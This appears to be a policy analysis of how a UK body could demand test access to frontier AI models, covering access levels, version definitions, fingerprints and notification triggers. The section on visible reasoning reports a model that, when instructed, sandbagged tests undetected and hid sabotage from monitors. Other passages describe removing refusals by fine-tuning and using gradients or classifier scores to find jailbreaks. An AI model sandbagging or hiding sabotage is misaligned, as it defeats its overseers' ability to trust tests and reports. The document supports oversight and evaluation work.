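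Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would come to about $2,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But 12 runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all of them.

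Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons for caution:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the set-up of a router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.

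The comparison between the models is more reliable than the absolute result. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that all three models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so refusals by those safeguards cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The router mistake makes it harder to tell whether the Astra models could have broken in from outside. AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve a model's performance, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do not prove that it could never succeed.

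AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a more limited conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The model averaged 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody was watching the network in AISI's test, so if evasion means avoiding detection, the test left out the skill in which Irregular found almost no improvement.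 Removing the safeguards did not show how the model would perform against a well-defended company. To find out, the testers would need a more realistic simulation that includes defenders.

### Visible reasoning and token probabilities

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide the full text from customers, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. A tester who can read it may be able to tell whether a wrong answer came from ignorance, misunderstanding or deliberate underperformance. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look safe.

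A notice that demanded only a model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, would give AISI a useful clue, but no assurance if the reasoning looked innocent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found these abilities mostly by instructing the model to be evasive, and in other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. Even so, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

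Token probabilities help with a different problem. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who could only read its answers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the probabilities, the tester can supply that answer and multiply together the probabilities of its tokens:

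P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

The method takes one request in the simplest case, but it covers only one wording of the answer, so the total risk could be higher. If the model reasons first, its answer also depends on the particular reasoning it wrote, and the tester would have to average over many chains of thought. The method therefore saves the most work for short answers, such as a choice between options A and B.

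A developer can supply the probabilities with little effort, but they can reveal more about the model than ordinary answers do. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who used the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and structure. The developer could limit this by giving testers the probabilities only for an agreed set of questions.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning access lets testers see what the model could do after further training. The testers supply the examples and the developer trains the model on its own computers, so the weights stay with the developer. This access is especially relevant if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then fine-tune the model.

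Before publishing the weights of the larger gpt-oss model in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. It then trained the model to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, where the model could use a web browser.

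The biology scores rose sharply on several tests. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the researchers' approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Extra training on 264 practice hacking challenges made little difference. The improvement on harder challenges was within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Three other ways of improving its performance each added at most four percentage points.

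Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and adding the browser, rather than to teaching the model more biology. A tester with a helpful-only version and a browser might therefore have found much of the same ability without fine-tuning. But this was one model, tested by its own developer more than a year ago. The hacking result in particular may not apply to current models, because gpt-oss often failed for basic reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

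Fine-tuning takes computing power, and the result depends on the training method. OpenAI used its best internal techniques, which may work much better than the fine-tuning service it sells to customers. If a notice gave AISI access only to that service, the tests could underestimate what a well-funded attacker would achieve. Fine-tuning can also produce a more dangerous model than the original, so the developer would want to delete it after the tests.

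As a compromise, the developer could do the training and let outsiders test the result. OpenAI did this with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On average across four of SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, a model OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The public body would have to check that the developer had made a serious effort, because half-hearted training would produce a reassuring score.

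### Inspecting the model's internal activity

A model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes a request. A tester who can read them might train a simple detector on examples of the model lying and telling the truth, then use it to look for signs of lying elsewhere. Testers can also change the activations to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Gradients show how a small change in one number would affect the output, and a program can use them to search for jailbreaks much more efficiently than a person guessing at prompts.

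These methods are the most promising way to look for behaviour that does not show in a model's answers or reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that these methods have uncovered harmful behaviour in open models that ordinary questioning missed. But a detector trained on known lies may miss unfamiliar kinds and can flag something harmless as a lie. If the testers find nothing, the model may still have a hidden behaviour that they did not know how to look for.

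Inspection would take more of the developer's time than the other methods, because the developer's engineers may need to build a secure way for outsiders to use internal systems. It also exposes valuable information, since a tester with enough activations and gradients could reconstruct parts of the model, possibly including some of its weights. The developer could reduce this risk by letting testers submit a program and take away only the results they need.

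### Weights on the developer's computers or the government's

The testers could instead work directly with the weights on the developer's computers, running almost any program they liked as long as they did not copy the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In their comparison of testing methods, it allows every technique that full white-box access does, including fine-tuning and inspecting the model's internal activity.

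The developer's main worry would be a tester smuggling out the weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes in a common format, which fits on a portable drive. The developer could ban drives and limit how much data leaves the system. At one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model would take more than five years. Testers can do a great deal within that limit because their results are usually much smaller than the model.

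Moving the weights to government computers would therefore add no new kind of test, but it would give AISI secrecy and independence. AISI could keep classified questions to itself, and the developer could not watch the tests, cut off access or change the model during them. AISI could also keep the version it had tested and repeat an experiment after the developer had moved on to a newer one.

To run a copy of the model's weights, the government would need enough computing power, the developer's software and help from its engineers. If the weights were stolen from government computers, the theft could not be reversed. Even if weights legally count as a document, that would not mean AISI could keep them safe. Before demanding a copy, a public body should have to show that it could not test the model with less sensitive questions.

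### What evaluators have actually had

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November 2026, shortly before the model's launch, according to Constantin. Voluntary arrangements can therefore already give AISI an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off. AISI has attached a similar warning to its published results from other models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts. AISI stressed that its tests did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model.

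For safeguard testing, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), more access than customers get. According to Charnock and colleagues, this included several versions of the classifiers, details of how the safeguards worked, known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores. The scores let a tester see which failed jailbreaks came closest to working and concentrate on improving those.

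Developers have given independent evaluators a mixture of access and assurances. OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This assurance is useful if true, but METR could not check it as it could have checked the results themselves. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

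As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). They relied on public information, so they could have missed a confidential arrangement that allowed it. Researchers had mostly shown the value of white-box methods on models with published weights, which they could study without anyone's permission.

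Even AISI's existing access can stop at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but an interruption that long could easily cover the whole period in which it would have tested a model. The interruption helps to explain why British ministers were holding talks that autumn "to retain access".

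### Matching the access to the question

A notice could ask for two accounts, one with the safeguards planned for release and one without any. If AISI's staff ran the same tests through both, the difference would show how much of the model's apparent safety came from its safeguards. The following terms are an illustration and do not come from any bill or proposal:

1. The developer must give authorised testers an account with every safeguard it plans to use at release, and a second account with the classifiers off and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.
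2. Both accounts must let the testers connect the model to the tools listed in this notice.
3. For the questions listed in this notice, the developer must also provide the model's full reasoning and the probability of each token in its answers.
4. The developer must train a copy of the model on examples supplied by the public body, using methods at least as effective as those it uses for its own safety tests.
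5. For each item, the public body must state the question it is trying to answer and why less intrusive access would not be enough.

AISI would rarely need all of this at once. Items 1 and 2 would be enough for many cyber tests, and AISI could leave out item 4 unless it had a particular reason to worry about further training. The table below gives a starting point for four common questions.

| Question | Least intrusive access likely to answer it | When to ask for more | What would remain uncertain |
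|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model at hacking? | API access with safeguards off, suitable tools and enough computing capacity | If the model seems to be underperforming, or users will be able to train it further | How it would do against active defenders, unless the test includes them |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | API access with safeguards off and a web browser | Fine-tuning, if the developer plans to publish the weights or sell fine-tuning; government computers, if the questions are too secret to share | Whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work |
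| How strong are the safeguards? | API access with the release safeguards on | Classifier scores and design details, if testers need to find weaknesses faster | Whether a new jailbreak will work after release |
| Does it hide dangerous behaviour? | Visible reasoning for a first check, then inspection of internal activity on the developer's computers | Direct work with the weights on the developer's computers, if the inspection tools are too limited | Whether the testers missed a behaviour they did not know how to look for |

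## Which version of a model a notice covers

Even if a notice requires the right kind of access, test results can be misleading if the developer supplies the wrong version of the model. If the statute refers only to "the model", the developer can choose which version to supply, or the two sides can spend the last weeks before release arguing about it.

### Why "the model" is ambiguous

A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints while training one model, and may later make separate versions for different customers. It also adds a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), classifiers, tools such as a web browser, and a limit on how long the model can reason. Changing any of these additions can alter test results, even if the model's weights stay the same.

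The software around a model can greatly change its test scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments, but 99% when different software connected it to the test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 seemed to get much worse when it returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier. Its score on one debugging test fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, explains that only three of the 12 tasks had reached the model. The classifier had sent the other nine to a different model, and the test scored each of those as zero.

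Product names don't make clear which version of a model someone means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is on general sale. Mythos has weaker safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted. A notice that named only Fable 5.1 would give testers the version less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities.

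A developer can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) records that the company did this with two of its models on 7 October. OpenAI published its safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A notice served on OpenAI in September for "GPT-6" could have covered all of these versions or none of them.

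### When testers and customers get different versions

Evaluators have often tested something other than the released product. In their joint pre-deployment report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the model they tested as "a version of" OpenAI's o1 model, then called it "o1". METR, which tested o1 separately, corrected a commentator who assumed it had tested the final model. It had tested an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI's safety document disclosed. Digital Watch reported that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

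In the best-known mismatch, in April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement had credited the score to an "experimental chat version" (Willison, 2025), but many readers missed this. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the version Meta released to the public came 32nd. The ranking did not affect anyone's safety, but a developer could tune a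 model for a safety test in the same way.

Some mismatches are deliberate, such as the lowered safeguards that OpenAI (2026) describes in some outside cyber tests. The problem arises when testers get only one version, or when readers apply the results from one version to another.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows the benefit of testing several versions of a model. SecureBio got access on 26 October and found that an early variant, with the biological classifiers off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Updated launch-candidate configurations arrived on 6 November, 11 days before release. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. If SecureBio had tested only those, it would not have learned how much the early variant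 relied on its classifiers.

SecureBio says that all its variants had "the same underlying model checkpoint", although one lacked both the classifiers and the model's own safeguards. The phrase could mean that OpenAI gave the same weights different instructions, or that it trained several versions from one shared starting point. A statute should therefore define "checkpoint" as one exact set of weights, so that any further training produces a new one.

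### How California and the EU deal with versions

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but does not define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a version qualifies. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports but don't need a framework, so they can decide case by case without announcing a rule. This discretion is tolerable in a law about publishing summaries, but in an access law it would let the recipient of a notice decide which versions the notice covered.

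The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, listed the copies it included: unmodified copies of a covered model, copies modified after training by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 computing operations. A developer could apply this list without judging whether a change was "substantial".

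The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a broader approach. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and that anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, produces another stage of the same model.

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. It becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) objects that fine-tuning has materially changed models' capabilities with far less compute. The same objection applies to any UK definition of a substantial change that relies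 on compute alone.

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues accept that one model can have many versions. When a developer assesses risk, "model" generally includes the model's most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer may require the developer to update its Model Report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

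The code also reduces the work for less risky members of a model family. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it may be able to treat Sonnet as "similarly safe or safer" and skip the independent evaluation that the code would otherwise require. To do so, the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario for Sonnet, find no meaningful increase in benchmark scores and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

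The EU code's approach comes closest of these to suiting an access notice, because it describes versions by what they do and how people use them. But the code applies its definition "as the context requires", which would be too vague for a demand backed by penalties.

### Three definitions and five versions

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron. The public body tests it on 500 hacking tasks and treats a score of 60% as dangerous. The body serves its notice on 5 May.

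| Version | What changed | Score as supplied | Score with safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, 2 March | Halfway through training, with no safeguards yet | 41% | 41% |
| Version without safeguards, 20 April | Fully trained, and follows every request | 70% | 70% |
| Release candidate, 4 May | Refuses dangerous requests and has classifiers | 3% | 68% |
| Launch version, 18 May | Further training and twice as long to reason | 4% | 76% |
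| Later update, 1 September | More training and new tools, under the same name | 6% | 85% |

The notice could name one version, such as "the Heron release candidate of 4 May". It could cover every release candidate, meaning any version the developer intends to release, including replacements and updates. Or it could cover any version that scores at least 60%, in which case the versions covered would differ greatly depending on whether the safeguards are on.

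| Definition | Early checkpoint | Without safeguards | Release candidate | Launch version | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named version | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any release candidate | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least 60% as supplied | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| At least 60% with safeguards removed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a notice names a version, the developer knows exactly what it must provide. But the public body has to know that the version exists, and the developer can make the notice useless by training the model a little more. Here the testers would examine a model that scores 68%, while customers would get one that would score 76% if someone bypassed its safeguards.

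The release-candidate definition covers the product through both changes, but it leaves out the version without safeguards, which testers need to measure capability. It also depends on the developer's intentions, so a developer could say it was still comparing three versions and had not chosen a candidate. The statute could address this by treating every shortlisted version as a candidate.

The capability threshold, measured with safeguards removed, covers the four most dangerous versions. It would also cover models that developers use only internally, and perhaps dozens of nearly identical checkpoints from the end of training. Someone has to test a version to find out whether it meets the threshold, and that will usually be the developer. A threshold based on hacking would miss a version of Heron that was dangerous only in biology.

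None of the three definitions covers the early checkpoint. Testers wouldn't often need it, but it could show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Testers would also have reason to suspect deliberate underperformance if a later version, with its safeguards off, did worse than the checkpoint.

A statute could define the model broadly and make each notice choose among its versions. The following wording is only an illustration:

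1. "Model" means every version that a developer, or anyone acting for it, has produced from the same main training run, whatever its name.
2. A notice must identify the versions that the public body needs to test. It may identify a version by its purpose, such as "the version intended for release", in which case it also covers any replacement.
3. The developer must, on request, list the versions it holds, with the date and purpose of each.

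For Heron, the public body could ask for the version without safeguards and the version intended for release. Paragraph 1 does not cover a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, because the smaller model comes from a different training run. It may still have many of the same abilities, so the public body would need to name it separately.

### Identifying a version by its fingerprint

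A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets the developer and AISI check that they mean the same file. It is a fixed-length code calculated from the file's contents, and is 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a completely different code. The developer can calculate the hash without giving anyone the weights, so AISI could record which version it tested and later check whether the developer released the same one.

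The fingerprint should cover more than the weights, because Fable 5 and Astra produced very different scores when only the surrounding software changed. The developer should provide a separate fingerprint for the weights, the system prompt, each classifier and the software that connects the model to its tools, and should list the reasoning limit and other settings.

Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but a tester using an API cannot see which file is producing the answers. An inspector could watch the developer calculate the fingerprint and load the model. Some chips can also produce a signed record of the software they are running. The EU code already recommends such hardware, where appropriate, to protect unreleased weights.

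A fingerprint also cannot measure how much a model has changed. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the fingerprint completely but may barely affect the model's behaviour. To find out whether a difference matters, testers have to run the model again. CAISI did something similar with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI reported that CAISI had early access and later tested the released system too.

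### Keeping old checkpoints

A fingerprint is little help in repeating a test if the developer has deleted the file. Existing rules, including SB 53's duty to keep unredacted documents, mostly cover paperwork. Under the EU code, developers should keep certain technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. They should also keep a secure register of every place where they store unreleased weights, but this does not oblige them to keep any particular checkpoint.

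Storage would be cheap for a frontier developer. If each checkpoint takes up two terabytes, storing 300 of them would cost $12,000 a month at $20 a terabyte. The security risk matters more, because a thief needs only one copy. OpenAI began encrypting checkpoints as part of its tighter security for Astra and similar models, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, but the encryption keys still need protection.

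A duty to keep every checkpoint would be excessive. A statute could instead require the developer to keep, for perhaps two years, each version that outside testers used or customers received, plus a few checkpoints from different stages of training. The developer should be able to ask permission to delete an especially dangerous version sooner, such as one it had fine-tuned to help with biological weapons. It could keep the training data and instructions needed to recreate that version, although these would need protection too.

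### Reporting changes after testing

Developers change release candidates for good reasons, such as fixing problems that testers have found. A ban on changes during testing could force a developer to release a model with a known weakness. If developers instead had to report changes, they could fix such problems, and testers could decide whether their results still hold.

The developer could report any change to the weights, safeguards, system prompt, tools or reasoning limit within one working day and before release. After launch, it could release urgent security fixes first and report them the next day. Each report should include the old and new fingerprints, the reason for the change and any test results. Most reports would need no response.

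To decide whether a change is substantial, the public body could repeat a short set of tests with safeguards on and off. The sets must be large enough to detect a real difference. If each version attempts *n* separate tasks and succeeds on proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

Heron's score with safeguards removed rose by eight percentage points between the release candidate and the launch version. With 500 tasks, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the increase is probably real. If the testers had used only 100 tasks, the margin would have been about 12 points and they could not have ruled out chance.

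A fixed limit on the change in score would be easy to apply, but a developer could make several small changes that each stayed below it. The public body should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully tested rather than the previous version. A change should also count as substantial if it gives the model a new way to cause harm, such as access to a user's bank account, even if its scores stay the same. Such a change might restart the testing window.

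Testers could repeat fewer assessments if they left a safety margin in the first one. METR, which had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, also considered whether incremental further development could make the model dangerous. If the public body concluded that Heron would remain safe even after a modest improvement, the developer could make small changes without a full new assessment. The margin would have to be large, because better tools or more time to reason can improve a model's results without further training.

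## Standing duties or case-by-case notices

Parliament could impose a standing duty on developers to give access to every model that meets a legal definition, or let the public body issue discretionary notices for the models it wants to see. A standing duty applies automatically, so developers can plan for it and nobody has to single them out. The UK's existing information notices are discretionary. This approach can leave out models that raise no concern, but the public body has to know that a model exists before it can demand access.

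A public body often won't know which companies have unreleased models that it should investigate. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) discusses a US federal bill that would let regulators request code, data and weights, but only if they already knew which companies to investigate. The paper calls this problem circular, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

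Under a hybrid system, developers would have to tell the public body about every qualifying model, and the body would serve access notices only for the ones it wanted to test. The UK already screens company takeovers in this way.

### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine deals that might threaten national security. A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before taking control of a business that does certain sensitive work in any of 17 areas of the economy, including AI. One aim, according to a UK Government review of the rules, is to alert ministers to the deals they are most likely to "call in" for a full assessment. Ministers can also call in deals that nobody has notified. *UK FDI*, by the law firm White & Case, explains that some companies notify voluntarily because they think a call-in is likely.

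Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) reports that the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory. It reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 of them, or 4.4%. It also called in six deals that nobody had notified, after what the law firm Bristows describes as market monitoring. Ministers imposed conditions on eight deals and blocked one. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that 98.9% of deals went ahead without intervention.

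The government handled about 22 notifications for every deal it called in, a lot of paperwork for both sides. But notification alone would have missed one in ten call-ins, and only five of the nine final decisions began with notified acquisitions. An AI statute would need a similar call-in power for models outside its notification rules.

The government also identified 42 possible offences of completing a deal without approval. It fined nobody, though it can still impose conditions on a completed takeover.

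### How many models could AISI test?

Few companies train frontier models, so an AI scheme would produce far fewer notifications than a scheme for takeovers. A much larger share would need closer review, because the definition would pick out the most capable models. Each review would also take more work than reading about a takeover.

Suppose testing one model takes ten people four weeks, or 40 person-weeks. A team of 60 testers, each working 45 weeks a year, could test 67 models a year. If 15 developers each released two new models and made six substantial updates a year, testing everything would require 120 tests and about 107 testers. Under a hybrid, the original team could test all 30 new models and choose 37 of the 90 updates to test.

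A standing duty to give access would require developers to create accounts and reserve computing capacity that might go unused, because the public body would not have to test every model. Each extra account would also give intruders another possible way in.

The EU has chosen selective evaluation, and its capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff as its powers were about to begin. On the assumptions above, those staff could test about 40 models a year if they did nothing else. The UK may have more room to expand. The Prime Minister's Office said the latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to testing.

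### Training compute as a trigger

A standing duty and a hybrid both need to define the models they cover. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the EU's threshold, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act, gives California's. New York originally combined compute with a training-cost test, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains. The state has since adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

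| Law | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "high impact capabilities" | Capability shown by benchmarks or other technical methods; designation by the Commission |
| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, New York, original version | More than 10^26 operations | Computing costs above $100 million |
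| RAISE Act, New York, amended version | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |

Compute has a practical advantage because a developer can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the Act's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the Act covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Compute does well on the first point and reasonably well on the second, since a host's records can help to confirm the figure.

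The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If a model needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, an equally capable model will drop to a threshold *T* after this many years:

*t* = ln(*C* / *T*) / ln(*g*)

If training efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would fall to the Californian threshold in under eight months and to the EU's in about two years and nine months. If efficiency only doubled each year, this would take one year and a little over four years, respectively.

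Further training can also make a model more dangerous without using much compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^24 to make it much better at hacking. SB 53 counts both amounts, but the total of 9.5 × 10^25 is still below the threshold. If a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a published model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^26, SB 53 seems not to treat the start-up as a frontier developer, because its own compute is below the threshold. A compute threshold also does not measure gains from better tools or longer reasoning.

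As computing gets cheaper, more unremarkable models pass a fixed threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in late July. A UK statute should leave the number to regulations and require ministers to review it every year. Even with annual reviews, the threshold should be only one of several triggers.

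### Revenue, capability, designation and suspicion

A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts small companies, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train an exceptional model before earning anything. Revenue would be more useful for deciding who should pay for the testing.

Tested capability is closest to what the public body cares about. But the developer will usually do the testing, and a developer that hopes to avoid the law has a reason to test badly. A statute could require notification when a model beats every earlier model on a short list of hacking or biology tests. Regulations would have to name the tests and the conditions, because a vague capability test would invite the objection that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made when she signed the original RAISE Act. She objected that it imposed broad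 obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Ministers could also designate individual models, as the Commission can under the EU's AI Act, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This would cover efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. It would also let a minister pursue an unpopular company, or spare one that had promised investment in a marginal constituency. Ministers should therefore have to take AISI's advice and publish their reasons, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

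A reasonable suspicion test suits investigations into wrongdoing, such as the CMA's cartel cases. But a developer may build a dangerous model without doing anything wrong, and outsiders may have little evidence about the model before release. A statute could set a lower threshold, such as "reason to believe that the model may pose a serious risk", which a warning from an employee or a worrying result from a related model might meet. This power would work best as a backstop for models that the developer did not have to tell the regulator about.

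### Models that stay inside the company

If a duty begins only when a model goes on sale, the developer can keep its most powerful model indefinitely without giving anyone access. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. They said staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

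Internal use can be riskier than public release in some ways. Kwon and Casper point out that developers often give their own staff helpful-only versions of their models. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software and start new training runs. If something goes wrong, no customers or outside researchers are in a position to notice.

Existing laws treat internal deployment unevenly. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. Large developers' published frameworks must also cover decisions to use a model "extensively internally", but SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the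 AI Act doesn't apply to a model they never release.

The public body would need to know about a model before internal deployment starts, ideally when the developer plans the main training run, and be able to serve a notice at any point afterwards. A UK statute could treat internal deployment as starting when staff first use a model for ordinary work, or when the model first gains the ability to change live systems or start training runs. But the models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, before any ordinary use.

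Internal models may also change every few days, with no launch to prompt a new notification. Regular updates to the public body would be more practical than a separate filing for each change.

The statute's definition of external deployment should also cover products based on a model that customers can't use directly, because people outside the company would be relying on the model's work. Mills reports that some people foresee companies keeping their best models to themselves but offering products based on them in science, mathematics and business. A developer might, for instance, sell drug designs without letting any customer send the model a request.

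### Publishing the weights

If a developer discovers that a model on its own computers is dangerous, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but it can't do either to copies of published weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap in the UK's framework. It also warns that Chinese developers' open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

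Models with published weights are the best case for a standing duty. If the public body overlooks a model available only through an API, it can still serve a notice after launch, and the developer can act on the results. Once weights are published, testing can only help the government work out what to prepare for. Developers should have to give access before publishing the weights of any frontier model, including access to a fine-tuned version.

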